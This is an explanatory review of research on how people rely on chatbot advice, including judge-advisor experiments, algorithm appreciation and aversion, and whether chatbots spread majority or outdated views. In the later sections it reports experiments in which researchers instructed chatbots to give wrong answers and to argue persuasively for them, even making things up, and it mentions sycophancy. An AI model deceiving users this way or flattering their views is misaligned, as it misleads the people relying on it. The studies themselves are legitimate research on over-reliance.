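# Over-reliance on AI advice and the influence of majority or outdated views in chatbot answers

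## How machine advice could spread common or outdated opinions

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to produce new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. According to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), 42 percent of US adults use chatbots to search for information. A larger share, six in ten, read the AI summaries at the top of search results, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

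When a question about politics, morals or history has no settled answer, a chatbot that hasn't been told to take a side might repeat the most common view in the text it learned from, or a view that was common when that text was written but no longer is. If people also tend to accept what machines tell them, a single chatbot could nudge many of them toward the same view.

For that to happen, four things have to be true together:

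- People adopt the chatbot's answer.
- The answer leans towards a majority view or an outdated one.
- Adopting it changes what people think, and not just what they hand in at work or school.
- The change runs in the same direction for many people.

Any step in this process can fail. A student can paste an answer into an essay without believing it, so their opinion doesn't change. A chatbot that mostly agrees with its users, a tendency researchers call sycophancy, would leave users' opinions where they were or drive them further apart. Even if every step happens, the result is not always bad, since the common view is correct on some questions and people who move towards it end up better informed. Each of the nine cases below tests one or more of these steps.

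### The judge-advisor experiment

Psychologists have a standard way of measuring how far people adopt advice. In a judge-advisor experiment a participant, the judge, makes an estimate, for instance of the distance between two cities. The judge then sees an estimate from someone or something else and may revise. The weight on advice is the share of the distance from the first answer to the advice that the judge moves:

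weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If the first guess is 100, the advice is 200 and the final answer is 150, the judge has moved 50 out of a possible 100, so the weight is 0.5. A final answer of 100 would give a weight of 0, and 200 would give 1. A judge who went down to 90 would score −0.1, but researchers usually record negative scores as 0, which slightly raises the average weight.

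*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (2023) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Participants moved their answers 32 percent of the way towards the advice even when the advisor's description suggested low quality, compared with 37 percent when it was neutral and 48 percent when it suggested high quality. The true figures may be somewhat lower, because the pattern of published results suggests that some studies with weaker effects were never published.

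Whether 37 percent is a lot depends on how good the advice is. If judge and advisor are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best policy is to average their estimates, giving the advice a weight of 0.5. By that standard people give advice too little weight, a tendency called egocentric discounting. More generally, for unbiased estimates with independent errors, the weight that minimizes expected squared error is the judge's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. If the advisor's error variance is a third of the judge's, the best weight is 0.75. A user may therefore be right to rely heavily on a chatbot that is much more accurate on the subject than they are.

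People also followed advice more closely on some types of question than others. When the advisor's description was neutral, they moved about 35 percent of the way toward the advice on estimates with one correct answer and 55 percent on subjective or uncertain ones. The higher figure is some reason to worry about contested opinions, but "subjective" here covers things like stock forecasts and ratings of service providers. These judgments aren't part of anyone's identity, so people may not give up a view on abortion as readily.

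If everyone receives the same advice and gives it the same weight, w, the average answer moves the fraction w of the way to the advice, and the spread between people shrinks to 1 − w of what it was. For example, suppose a group's first guesses average 100 with a standard deviation of 20. If everyone is then shown the answer 200 and gives it a weight of 0.37, their final answers average 137 with a standard deviation of 12.6. The group shifts and bunches together even though each person gives the advice less weight than their own first guess. If each person had a different advisor, much of the shift could cancel out.

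All of this concerns advice in general, mostly on numerical estimates. A separate question is whether people follow advice more (algorithm appreciation) or less (algorithm aversion) when they are told it comes from an algorithm.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Whether a weight of 1 is sensible depends on whether the advice was right, so research on AI advice also uses the terms over-reliance and under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, gives the usual definitions: over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. For estimates on a scale, over-reliance also includes giving advice more weight than its accuracy justifies.

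When a question has a right answer, over-reliance means starting with that answer and switching after seeing wrong advice, while under-reliance means keeping a wrong answer after seeing correct advice. A user who starts out wrong and accepts a correction has made neither mistake. Calling this over-reliance because the user followed the machine's advice would treat all successful advice as a problem.

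Researchers disagree about whether it is over-reliance when a user starts with a wrong answer, sees the machine give the same answer and keeps it. The older convention includes such cases, but a newer one, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, excludes them because the advice changed nothing. Ten of the 22 experiments follow each convention and the other two use a third scheme, so rates of over-reliance from different studies may not be comparable. The newer convention seems the better guide to the spread of opinions because it counts only people whose answers changed because of the advice.

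The experiments also differ from ordinary life. In 20 of the 22, participants committed to an answer before seeing the advice. People who ask a chatbot a question often have no answer yet, and they seem likely to give up a hunch more easily if they never wrote it down. Participants in 20 of the 22 were also laypeople or paid online workers, often doing tasks that had little to do with anything they knew or cared about.

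Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that measuring over-reliance should become central to work on language models. The risks they list include high-stakes errors and the loss of people's own skills. Opinions pose a difficulty that these risks do not, because measuring over-reliance requires a correct answer to compare against. There is no such answer to whether a tax is fair, so an experiment can show that people moved towards the chatbot's answer but not that they were wrong to do so.

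### How a chatbot comes to its answer

Developers first train a model to predict the next word across a very large collection of text, most of it from the web. The trained model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a given text, so views that appear often in the training text tend to get high probabilities.

The way a language model chooses words can exaggerate the majority view in its training text. Suppose 60 percent of the relevant text takes one view of what a family is and 40 percent takes another. A model that answered in proportion would give the common view six times out of ten, but a model that always chose the most likely continuation would give it every time. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger et al., 2021) describes always choosing the most probable word as a way a single view could become entrenched. This example is simplified,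 because models choose words rather than views, and chatbots commonly add some randomness to the choice.

At this stage, a model continues text but does not yet work well as an assistant. In preference tuning, people, or another model in their place, choose between possible answers, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. This training shapes a chatbot's conversational style and can also change which opinions it expresses. Developers then add standing instructions, which the user normally does not see. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, call these a pre-prompt and note that every conversation begins with one.

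A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training text contains nothing. Researchers can detect it by testing the model. *Dated Data* (2024) measured how well several models predicted New York Times articles from each month, and the predictions worsened in early 2020, when the newest web crawl in their training data ended. But a late cutoff does not guarantee up-to-date answers. If an agency replaced a rule one month before the cutoff, the training text may contain ten years of pages explaining the old rule and only a handful explaining the new one.

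Retrieval is the usual remedy for outdated training data. The system searches for documents that match the question, adds them to the user's prompt and has the model answer from them. This can supply facts newer than the model's training data. But the answer then depends on which pages the search finds, and some may be outdated because old pages stay online.

### Whose majority, and outdated in what sense

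"The majority view" could mean the view of most of the public, which a good survey can find, or the most common view in the training text. There is no reason to expect the two to match, because groups of people do not write in proportion to their size. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to. A 2016 survey had found that 67 percent of Reddit's US users were men and 64 percent were between 18 and 29.

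A finding that a chatbot "gives the majority view" means little unless it is clear which group's majority is meant. The raters whose preferences steer the tuning are a far smaller group than the public. A view that is uncommon among the public and rare in the training text could still become the chatbot's default because most raters liked answers that expressed it. If most experts on a question hold a view that most of the public rejects, a chatbot that repeats the expert view pulls people away from common opinion, which is usually an improvement on factual matters.

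"Outdated" is also ambiguous, because it can describe a fact or an attitude. Anyone can check a chatbot's answer against a dated document to see whether it gives last year's voter registration deadline or a superseded treatment guideline, but no such document exists for attitudes. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of writers who once referred to any doctor or lawyer as "he" by default and now use "she" or "they" as well. Calling the older habit outdated means that some group no longer follows it, so one again has to name the group and show the change with surveys or evidence of usage. Age alone does not make an attitude mistaken. Retrieval also helps less with attitudes, since there may be no single page to find.

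### The worry in 2021

Before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Bender, Gebru and colleagues warned that language models might fix past values in place, a risk they called "value-lock". They argued that social movements change how people talk, and that a technology relying on older text "reifies older, less-inclusive understandings". They thought even large companies probably could not afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up.

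The paper's main example partly counts against its concern that models will preserve outdated views. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and went back to write about earlier ones. A movement that produces that much text changes what later models learn. The paper acknowledges that the danger is greatest for movements that get little coverage and leave little written record.

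Weidinger and colleagues, who used the term "value lock-in", extended the concern from single answers to society as a whole. Widely used models might amplify majority norms and crowd out minority perspectives. People might then adopt those norms in their own writing, which would become training text for the next models. The paper describes this loop as a possibility and does not measure it.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) measured how much worse language models predict text written after their training data ends. They trained one model on text from before October 2017 and another on the same amount of text, including some from 2018 and 2019, then tested both on articles from those two years. The first model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, was up to 16 percent higher, and the gap widened as the articles got newer. Making the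 model larger did not solve the problem, but continuing to train it on new text helped. The model also predicted newly common words better once they had appeared in an article. Perplexity for these words fell from about 695 at their first appearance to about 76 at the second, provided the first was still within the stretch of text the model could take into account. Retrieval relies on much the same ability to use new information in the text supplied to the model.

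Lazaridou and colleagues remark in a single sentence that the stale model also struggled with terms such as "MeToo" and "BlackLivesMatter", where public perception had shifted. That remark is often the closest thing to evidence in early discussions of outdated attitudes, but it is weak evidence because it concerns how well a small model predicted words in news articles. Nobody asked the model about either movement, and no reader saw its output.

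The 2021 papers are also out of date because developers now release new models far more often than Bender, Gebru and colleagues expected, and chatbots routinely search the web. Both changes address outdated facts more directly than the influence of majority views, which a model can learn just as well from this year's text.

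## The same advice labelled as an algorithm's or as a crowd's

When a chatbot repeats the most common view in its training text, the user gets a crowd's opinion presented as a machine's. People might treat the same content differently if it were labelled as what most people online think. Researchers measure the effect of the label by keeping the advice fixed and changing only the description of its source.

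Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, ran three judge-advisor experiments with about 1,500 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They registered their plans publicly in advance. Participants estimated how many people were in each of ten photographs and received advice attributed to either "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or "the average guess of 5000 other ...". The advice was the same under both labels, so any difference in how much weight participants gave it came from the wording.

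The crowds ranged from 15 to 5,000 people. Half of the photographs were hard, and each easy photograph was a quarter of a hard one, enlarged to the same size. A crowd is a demanding comparison for the algorithm because the average of thousands of guesses is often accurate and people tend to respect it more than one person's opinion.

### What the algorithm label added

In the first experiment, each of the 530 participants saw only one of the two labels. The algorithm label increased the weight on advice by 0.108 for easy photographs and by a further 0.036 for hard ones. If someone's first guess was 100 people away from the advice, the label moved their final guess about 11 people closer to it on an easy photograph and 14 on a hard one. The effect of difficulty was about as large, with the weight on advice between 0.08 and 0.15 higher for hard photographs, depending on what else the analysis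 took into account.

In the second experiment, 514 people saw both labels, on five photographs each. On average, the algorithm label increased reliance on the advice by 0.069. When Bogert and colleagues separated easy photographs from hard ones, they detected an effect only on the hard ones and concluded that these accounted for all of it. That may be slightly too strong, since their estimate for easy photographs was 0.027, with a margin of error from −0.013 to 0.067. Still, the label clearly mattered more when the task was hard. One plausible reason is that people expect a computer to be able to count 3,000 heads, but doubt that a crowd can do it any better than they can.

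The advice in both experiments was always the correct answer, so following it more closely made people more accurate and was not over-reliance.

The third experiment made over-reliance possible by including bad advice. Half of the advice was correct and half was double the correct number, such as 2,000 when the answer was 1,000. Participants gave bad advice about 0.11 less weight than good advice when it was labelled as a crowd's, and a little over 0.14 less when it was labelled as an algorithm's. Bogert and colleagues describe this as people penalizing algorithms more than crowds for bad advice.

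The coefficients suggest that people still followed bad advice more when it was labelled as an algorithm's than as a crowd's. The algorithm label added about 0.09 to the weight on correct advice and about 0.06 when the advice was double the true number. The algorithm's influence fell more than the crowd's, but it started higher.

People also seem to have had trouble spotting bad advice on hard photographs. The analysis includes a term for how the effect of advice quality changes with difficulty, and its value is −0.146. If Bogert and colleagues coded that term like the others, it cancels the 0.11 advantage that good advice had on easy photographs, so people followed good and bad advice about equally on hard ones. That would be the most worrying result in the paper, because the algorithm label also had its largest effect on hard photographs.

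Moving towards a wrong number can still improve an estimate. Someone who guessed 400 for a crowd of 1,000, saw advice of 2,000 and moved halfway would finish at 1,200, much closer to the truth. The weights alone therefore don't show how often bad advice made people's estimates worse.

### Before and after people see a mistake

For some years, psychologists had been debating how people react to algorithms, and two papers framed the debate. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants forecast either how well business students had done in their degrees or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. They then chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, usually their own, would determine their bonus. Before choosing, some participants saw the model's past forecasts next to the right answers, some saw the human's, some saw both and some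 saw neither.

The model's forecasts were more accurate than the humans' in all five studies. The humans' error was 15 to 29 percent higher for the students and 90 to 97 percent higher for the airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it. Of those who had seen both the model and the human perform, 83 percent had seen the model do better. When Dietvorst and colleagues looked only at this group, the drop was statistically significant in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison. Seeing a human's larger mistakes did not make people significantly less likely to choose the human.

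Part of the explanation may be that people expected far too much of the model, so seeing its record was bound to disappoint them. In the largest study, participants with no experience of the task thought it would rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, tested people who had not seen the algorithm make a mistake and found the opposite preference. Their first three experiments are the closest match to a chatbot that passes on a common view, because the advice was the average of earlier participants' answers. Averaging is a very simple algorithm, so the researchers truthfully described the advice either as an algorithm's output or as other people's estimate.

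When participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, they moved 45 percent of the way to the advice if it was labelled as an algorithm's and 30 percent if it was labelled as coming from people. The figures were 37 and 21 percent for predicting the chart positions of songs, and 38 and 26 percent for predicting whether one stranger would find another attractive. In the previous section's example of a group that sees the answer 200, using the photograph task's percentages, relabelling the same crowd's opinion as an algorithm's would raise the final average from 130 to 145 and cut the standard deviation from 14 to 11.

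Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers wrongly expected people to follow the advice more when it was labelled as human.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that people in Dietvorst's studies who had not yet seen any forecasts either preferred the model or were indifferent. When they reran the airline task without showing any past performance, 88 percent of participants chose the algorithm over another participant and 66 percent chose it over themselves. Much of the apparent distrust of machines in such choices is therefore people's confidence in their own judgment.

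A forecast can eventually be checked against what happened, and a date is easy to look up, but a user who asks whether a war was justified will probably never see a result that proves the chatbot wrong. Aversion that depends on seeing errors would therefore rarely develop from answers about contested opinions. Users might still distrust those answers because they have seen chatbots make mistakes on other subjects, but neither paper tests this.

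Ignoring a machine's advice can also lead to worse judgments. Logg and colleagues gave the same advice to 301 online workers and 70 US national security professionals, who made forecasts more often in their jobs. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source. When the advice was labelled as an algorithm's, they forecast less accurately than the online workers, which Logg and colleagues attribute to their refusal to use it. The evidence is thin because it rests on three forecasts, and the advice for one of them was badly wrong. It gave a 12 percent chance that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of 2016, and this happened on December 29.

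In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants how many people each piece of advice was based on. The human advice came from one person, picked at random, and the algorithm's came from 314 people. Someone trying to be accurate should move about halfway to one stranger's guess and almost all the way to the average of 314. Participants moved 24 percent of the way to the person's advice and 34 percent of the way to the algorithm's. They gave the algorithm's advice more weight, but the difference was much smaller than it should have been for accuracy. This doesn't mean that people should adopt the average opinion on a moral question.

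### Factual questions and personal ones

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (*Psychological Bulletin*, 2025), by Jackson Lu of MIT and seven colleagues, pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants to try to explain why some studies find appreciation of AI and others aversion. Lu and his colleagues propose that people prefer AI to humans only when they see the AI as more capable than a human at the task and see no need for treatment tailored to the individual. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as a task that meets both conditions, and therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis as tasks where people want someone who will recognize their particular circumstances.

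The review reports its results as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores. A d of about 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.5 as medium. Where both conditions held, people preferred AI by 0.27. Where either did not, they preferred humans by 0.50. Another meta-analysis, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), covered 440 results from two decades of consumer research and found a mild average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). They argue that this resistance depends heavily on context, is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it.

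The two conditions fit the experiments with crowd photographs well, since counting people is impersonal and people think computers are good at it. They also suggest that people will accept a chatbot's answer more readily on a factual question than on a personal or moral one. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* lists Bigman and Gray's 2018 paper, *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, among the pooled studies.

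The evidence for that prediction has several limits. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* explains that coders rated how capable AI seemed and how personal each task was, so the ratings may not match what the participants thought. The results also vary widely. With outliers removed, the predicted range for 80 percent of new studies meeting both conditions ran from −0.14 to 0.67, so even a favorable task could produce aversion. The preference for AI was also stronger in attitudes than in behavior, and people who trust AI more do not necessarily change their answers on its advice.

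The age of the reviewed articles is a bigger limitation. None on the supplement's list is dated later than 2022, so the review provides little evidence about chatbots that respond in conversation to what each user tells them. Such chatbots may seem more personal than a résumé filter.

Political and historical questions are also hard to place in these categories. Whether a tax is fair is a moral question, but the answer doesn't depend on the user's circumstances as a diagnosis does. Many people also encounter contested issues when they are asking for information. Someone who asks a chatbot what caused a war may treat the reply as fact, even though the choice of causes reflects a point of view. If so, people's reluctance to take moral advice from machines would protect them only when they recognized the advice as moral.

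### Several AI voices that agree

Bogert and colleagues compared advice labelled as an algorithm's with advice labelled as a crowd's, but several AI agents can also act as a crowd. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) put 127 people from the UK and the US into group chats with three AI agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each person discussed one factual claim and one question of values, and rated their opinion and confidence before the chat and after each of four rounds.

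In one version, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, one agent disagreed while two took the participant's side. In a third, the two supporters joined the dissenter one after the other. On factual claims, opinions changed fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed the participant throughout. The difference from the version where agents switched sides was medium to large, between 0.68 and 1.06 on a scale very similar to Cohen's d. Unanimous opposition also raised confidence quickly. On questions of values, the changes were smaller and less consistent, which fits the pattern in the 2025 review.

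The experiment is weaker evidence of conformity than these numbers suggest, because they measure how far opinions moved in either direction, and some participants moved away from the agents. When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, people often inferred that the agents were acting together and became firmer in their original view. In the overall analysis, the result for a measure that tracked direction narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052). Lee and Lee also had no comparison group of human advisors, so they can't say whether three people would have had more effect.

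Matching answers from three copies of one model are not independent evidence, and a user who treats them as independent will be more confident than the evidence justifies. The same mistake is possible when someone checks one chatbot's answer against another's, if both were trained on much of the same text.

### Advice about a pension

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to the decisions people care about than counting people for a small bonus is. In spring 2024 they asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a pension balance among eleven investment products. The participants were aged 35 to 55 and all had workplace pensions in which they bore the investment risk themselves. The balance was hypothetical, but a simulation of each person's portfolio determined a real bonus of between 500 and 30,000 won (up to roughly 20 US dollars).

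Participants chose a portfolio, then saw one that an AI had recommended and could revise their own. Half of them, chosen at random, saw a risky recommendation from GPT-4 Turbo, and the other half saw a cautious one from GPT-4o. About 37 percent of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final portfolios. Eighty-one percent of participants changed their portfolios, and they moved about halfway to the recommendation on average. A short explanation of the recommendation made no detectable difference.

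Including people who did not change their answers, the average weight on advice was 0.41, close to the 0.37 that people give to neutrally described advisors in the earlier meta-analysis. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, and Choi and colleagues did not test human advice, but there is no sign here that people gave up their own judgment because the advice came from an AI.

Some of the resistance was unjustified. After the task, 27 percent believed that their original portfolio offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the recommendation, which was true for only 3 percent. But following the advice was not clearly an improvement. The risky recommendation led people to take more risk for a higher expected return, but it did not detectably improve their return relative to risk.

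Giving employees the same advice also shifted their investments as a group. Those who saw the risky recommendation ended with about 14 percentage points more of their money in high-risk products than those who saw the cautious one. The shift was uniform partly because Choi and colleagues asked each model the same question 100 times and used only its most frequent answer. GPT-4 Turbo gave its most frequent answer 32 times and GPT-4o only 16 times. Ordinary users asking the same question would have received a wider range of portfolios, so some of the effect on the group would have cancelled out.

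### How much the label explains

In Logg and colleagues' first three experiments, people moved 21 to 30 percent of the way toward advice they thought came from other people, and another 12 to 16 percentage points when it was labelled as an algorithm's. The label makes a common view somewhat more influential, especially on hard factual questions, but most of the movement comes from people's ordinary habit of taking advice.

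A chatbot's writing style may also matter more than the label on its advice. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) reports an experiment in which 285 US adults rated financial advice. The researchers varied the style and the labelled source separately. According to a companion paper, *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), the facts, numbers and recommendation stayed the same, while the writing was neutral and analytical like an AI's, structured like an expert's or chatty like an online forum's. Style had the strongest effect on how people judged the message and its safety, while an expert label raised only some ratings, such as how knowledgeable the source seemed. People liked the expert style best even without a label. The experiment measured ratings, not decisions, but it suggests that a chatbot could gain influence by writing like an expert, whatever people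 think of AI.

Which way opinions move depends on what the chatbot says, so the label can't explain it. The experiments with crowd photographs also don't show how people respond to a chatbot on a question that divides the public. Their participants saw only a number and a one-line description of its source, whereas a chatbot's user gets a fluent argument, can ask follow-up questions and has usually chosen to consult the chatbot.

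## What people do when the chatbot is wrong

A chatbot can sound as sure when it is wrong as when it is right. Three sets of experiments from 2026 tested how people respond to wrong answers from a chatbot. All three used questions with a right answer, so the researchers could tell when someone had relied on the chatbot too much.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test whether people still admit they don't know an answer when they can ask a chatbot. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could always leave the answer blank or write that they didn't know. Some participants, chosen at random, could also see an answer from StepFun's language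 model Step 3.5 Flash.

Marcoccia and colleagues chose details that people rarely write about online, so the model had little to learn from, made up its answers and was almost always wrong. In the first experiment, participants asked the model their questions live. In the other four, they saw one of three wrong answers the model had given in the first.

Participants in the first experiment declined to answer 36 percent of the questions when they didn't have the AI and 6 percent when they did. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44 and 3 percent. The later experiments also varied whether money was at stake, and the last one automatically showed the AI's answer next to every question. The percentages in the table are shares of all the questions.

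| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined to answer, without AI → with AI | Correct, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, AI on request | No | 36% → 6% | – |
| 1b, AI on request | No | 44% → 3% | – |
| 2, AI on request | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| 2, AI on request | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 3, AI on request | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| 3, AI on request | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
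| 4, AI shown unasked | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| 4, AI shown unasked | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

In Experiment 3, with no money at stake, people working alone got 28 of every 100 questions right and 40 wrong, and declined to answer 32. With the AI, they got 11 right and 87 wrong, and declined 2. So on roughly 17 of every 100 questions, people who would have been right on their own were wrong with the AI. The share of correct answers would not have fallen if people had used the AI only for questions they could not answer.

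They were also much more confident. In Experiment 2, participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, average confidence was 30 without the AI and 76 with it, while correct answers fell from 28 to 10 percent. Asking about confidence may have encouraged guessing, since people without the AI declined to answer only 17 percent of the questions in that experiment, about half the rate in the other experiments.

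The rise in confidence helps to explain why so few people declined to answer. When money was at stake, participants gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering was worthwhile whenever the chance of being right was above 50 percent. People with the AI reported an average confidence of 74, so answering made sense given what they believed, but they believed the AI too much. People without it reported only 38 and still answered about four questions in five, so the AI did not cause all of the overconfidence.

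Showing participants the AI's advice automatically, as search engines now do with AI summaries, had about the same effect as letting them ask for it. This may be because participants who had a choice usually asked for it anyway, on an average of between 4.5 and 5.4 of the six questions.

Marcoccia and colleagues picked this model because it was wrong, and stronger models did much better on the same questions. The paper's supplement includes answers from three of them, given in July 2026. By the researchers' answer key, ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave acceptable answers to five of the six questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to at least three. All three got the question about Monica's vehicle, a blue Toyota Aygo, wrong. One answer per question is too little to measure a model's accuracy, but a person who copied any of these models would probably have beaten the 28 percent that people scored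 alone.

The researchers argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be explained as sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But the participants had no way of knowing that, and many had presumably used chatbots that were usually right about other things. Whether deferring was reasonable also depends on how much people gain when the AI is right, which these experiments can't show because the AI was almost never right.

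### When following the AI pays

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured how much a correct AI helped people and how much a faulty one hurt them. Across three experiments, 1,372 people solved short puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10.

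Participants with AI access had a GPT-4o chatbot beside each puzzle and could consult or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot solved about 46 percent of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71 percent of the puzzles it got right and 31 percent of those it got wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93 percent of its correct answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones. Their confidence averaged 77 percent, against 65 percent for people working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

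These figures show how accurate a chatbot has to be before access to it helps. Suppose it is right on a share p of such puzzles. Someone with access will then solve 71p + 31(1 − p) percent of them on average, and the break-even point is where this equals the 46 percent that people solve alone:

71p + 31(1 − p) = 46

40p = 15

p = 0.375

Access to the AI therefore helps whenever it is right more than 37.5 percent of the time on puzzles like these (36 percent using unrounded figures). Shaw and Nave rigged half of the AI's answers to be wrong, so it was right about half of the time, and access raised the average score from 46 to about 51 percent.

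Someone who copied every answer would score the same as the chatbot, so copying would beat working alone only if the chatbot was right more than 46 percent of the time. The actual break-even point is lower because people were somewhat selective. A correct chatbot closed nearly half the gap between people's unaided score and a perfect one, while a faulty one lowered that score by only about a third. Some people spotted faulty answers, and some may have consulted the chatbot mainly on puzzles they couldn't solve.

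This counts against the claim that deferring to an AI is irrational. Shaw and Nave themselves write that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice. But they worry about "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces both intuition and deliberate thought. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, where a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as with a calculator. In practice, they counted it as surrender whenever someone consulted the chatbot, got a faulty answer and submitted it. Across all three experiments, this happened in 73 percent of the cases where people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong.

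The measure probably overstates surrender. It counts people who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing as well as those who just copied the answer. It also includes people who would have made the same mistake anyway, since the faulty chatbot always gave the tempting answer and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The rate would be lower under the newer definition of over-reliance, which counts only people whose answers changed because of the advice. These experiments didn't record people's first answers, so the drop from 46 to 31 percent correct is a better guide to the harm.

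Whether deferring to the chatbot helps still depends on p, the probability that its answer is right, which the user can't see. On the film questions, p was close to zero for Step 3.5 Flash and apparently around five in six for two of the stronger models. Trusting the chatbot to the same degree would have greatly lowered a person's score with Step 3.5 Flash and greatly raised it with the other two. Participants never learned the model's name, and its wrong answers were as fluent as right ones would have been.

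Time pressure lowered scores but did not make people depend more on the quality of the AI. In the second experiment, with 485 people, a 30-second limit cut the share of puzzles that people solved alone from 47 to 33 percent. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, the share fell from 80 to 71 percent when the chatbot was correct and from 20 to 12 percent when it was faulty. The gap between these two conditions stayed at about 60 percentage points.

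### Learning that an assistant is unreliable

Users wouldn't need to know a chatbot's accuracy in advance if they could learn it quickly enough from experience. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether people would learn how far to trust an assistant by giving them five conversations in a row with the same one.

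Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and said how sure they were of each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with the assistant for up to five minutes each and could change their answers. Jones and colleagues told the assistant which answer to argue for and to be as persuasive as possible, and allowed it to make things up. In the first four conversations it was always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer.

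The third experiment was the hardest test for the assistant. The 420 participants were psychology students, and the final question for each student was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95 percent. About half had conversations with the assistant, and the rest saw a one-line hint. Some saw the correct answer after every question, and others never did.

Among those who had conversations and received this feedback, 67 percent switched if the assistant had been right four times in a row, compared with 21 percent if it had been wrong four times. Without feedback, 38 percent switched if the assistant had always been right and 48 percent if it had always been wrong. That difference is small enough to be chance, so it doesn't show that people preferred the bad assistant, but they didn't learn to avoid it.

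Everyone who switched in that last conversation gave up a correct answer for a wrong one, so feedback also had a downside. It gave people good reason to trust an assistant with a perfect record, which made them easier to mislead later. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI assistants starts high and is lost rather than gained. This fits most of their results, but the gap between 67 percent with feedback and 38 percent without it suggests that a confirmed record can also add trust.

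People switched answers more readily when they were unsure. In the first two experiments, participants had little confidence in their answer to the final question, and the researchers estimated that about 40 percent would have switched by chance. With feedback, 95 percent switched to the answer of the assistant that had always been right, and 61 percent switched to that of the assistant that had always been wrong, even though the screen had confirmed each of its four errors. Without feedback, the figures were 90 and 89 percent.

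Part of the problem was that people noticed errors without acting on them. In the second experiment, participants who got no feedback rated the always-right assistant as making fewer mistakes than the always-wrong one, yet they followed both equally in the final conversation. In the third, people who got no feedback accepted 81 percent of the true answers the assistant urged on them in the early conversations and only 48 percent of the false ones. They seem to have thought the assistant was wrong about a particular question without concluding that it was a bad assistant.

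### Human advisors and the advantage of the truth

The fourth experiment compared the AI, this time GPT-5, with other participants acting as advisors. Everyone who received advice also got feedback. They ended up agreeing with the advisor after 83 percent of conversations with the AI and 65 percent of conversations with a human. These figures include conversations in which the advisor supported the participant's original answer. In first conversations where the advisor disagreed, the figures were 83 and 50 percent.

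The human advisors were ordinary people randomly assigned an answer to defend, so the study compared the AI with strangers rather than experts. Their typical message was 56 characters long, compared with 237 for the AI. Even when their assigned answer was true, they sometimes supported it with false statements, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. They did this in 35 percent of conversations, compared with 5 percent for the AI.

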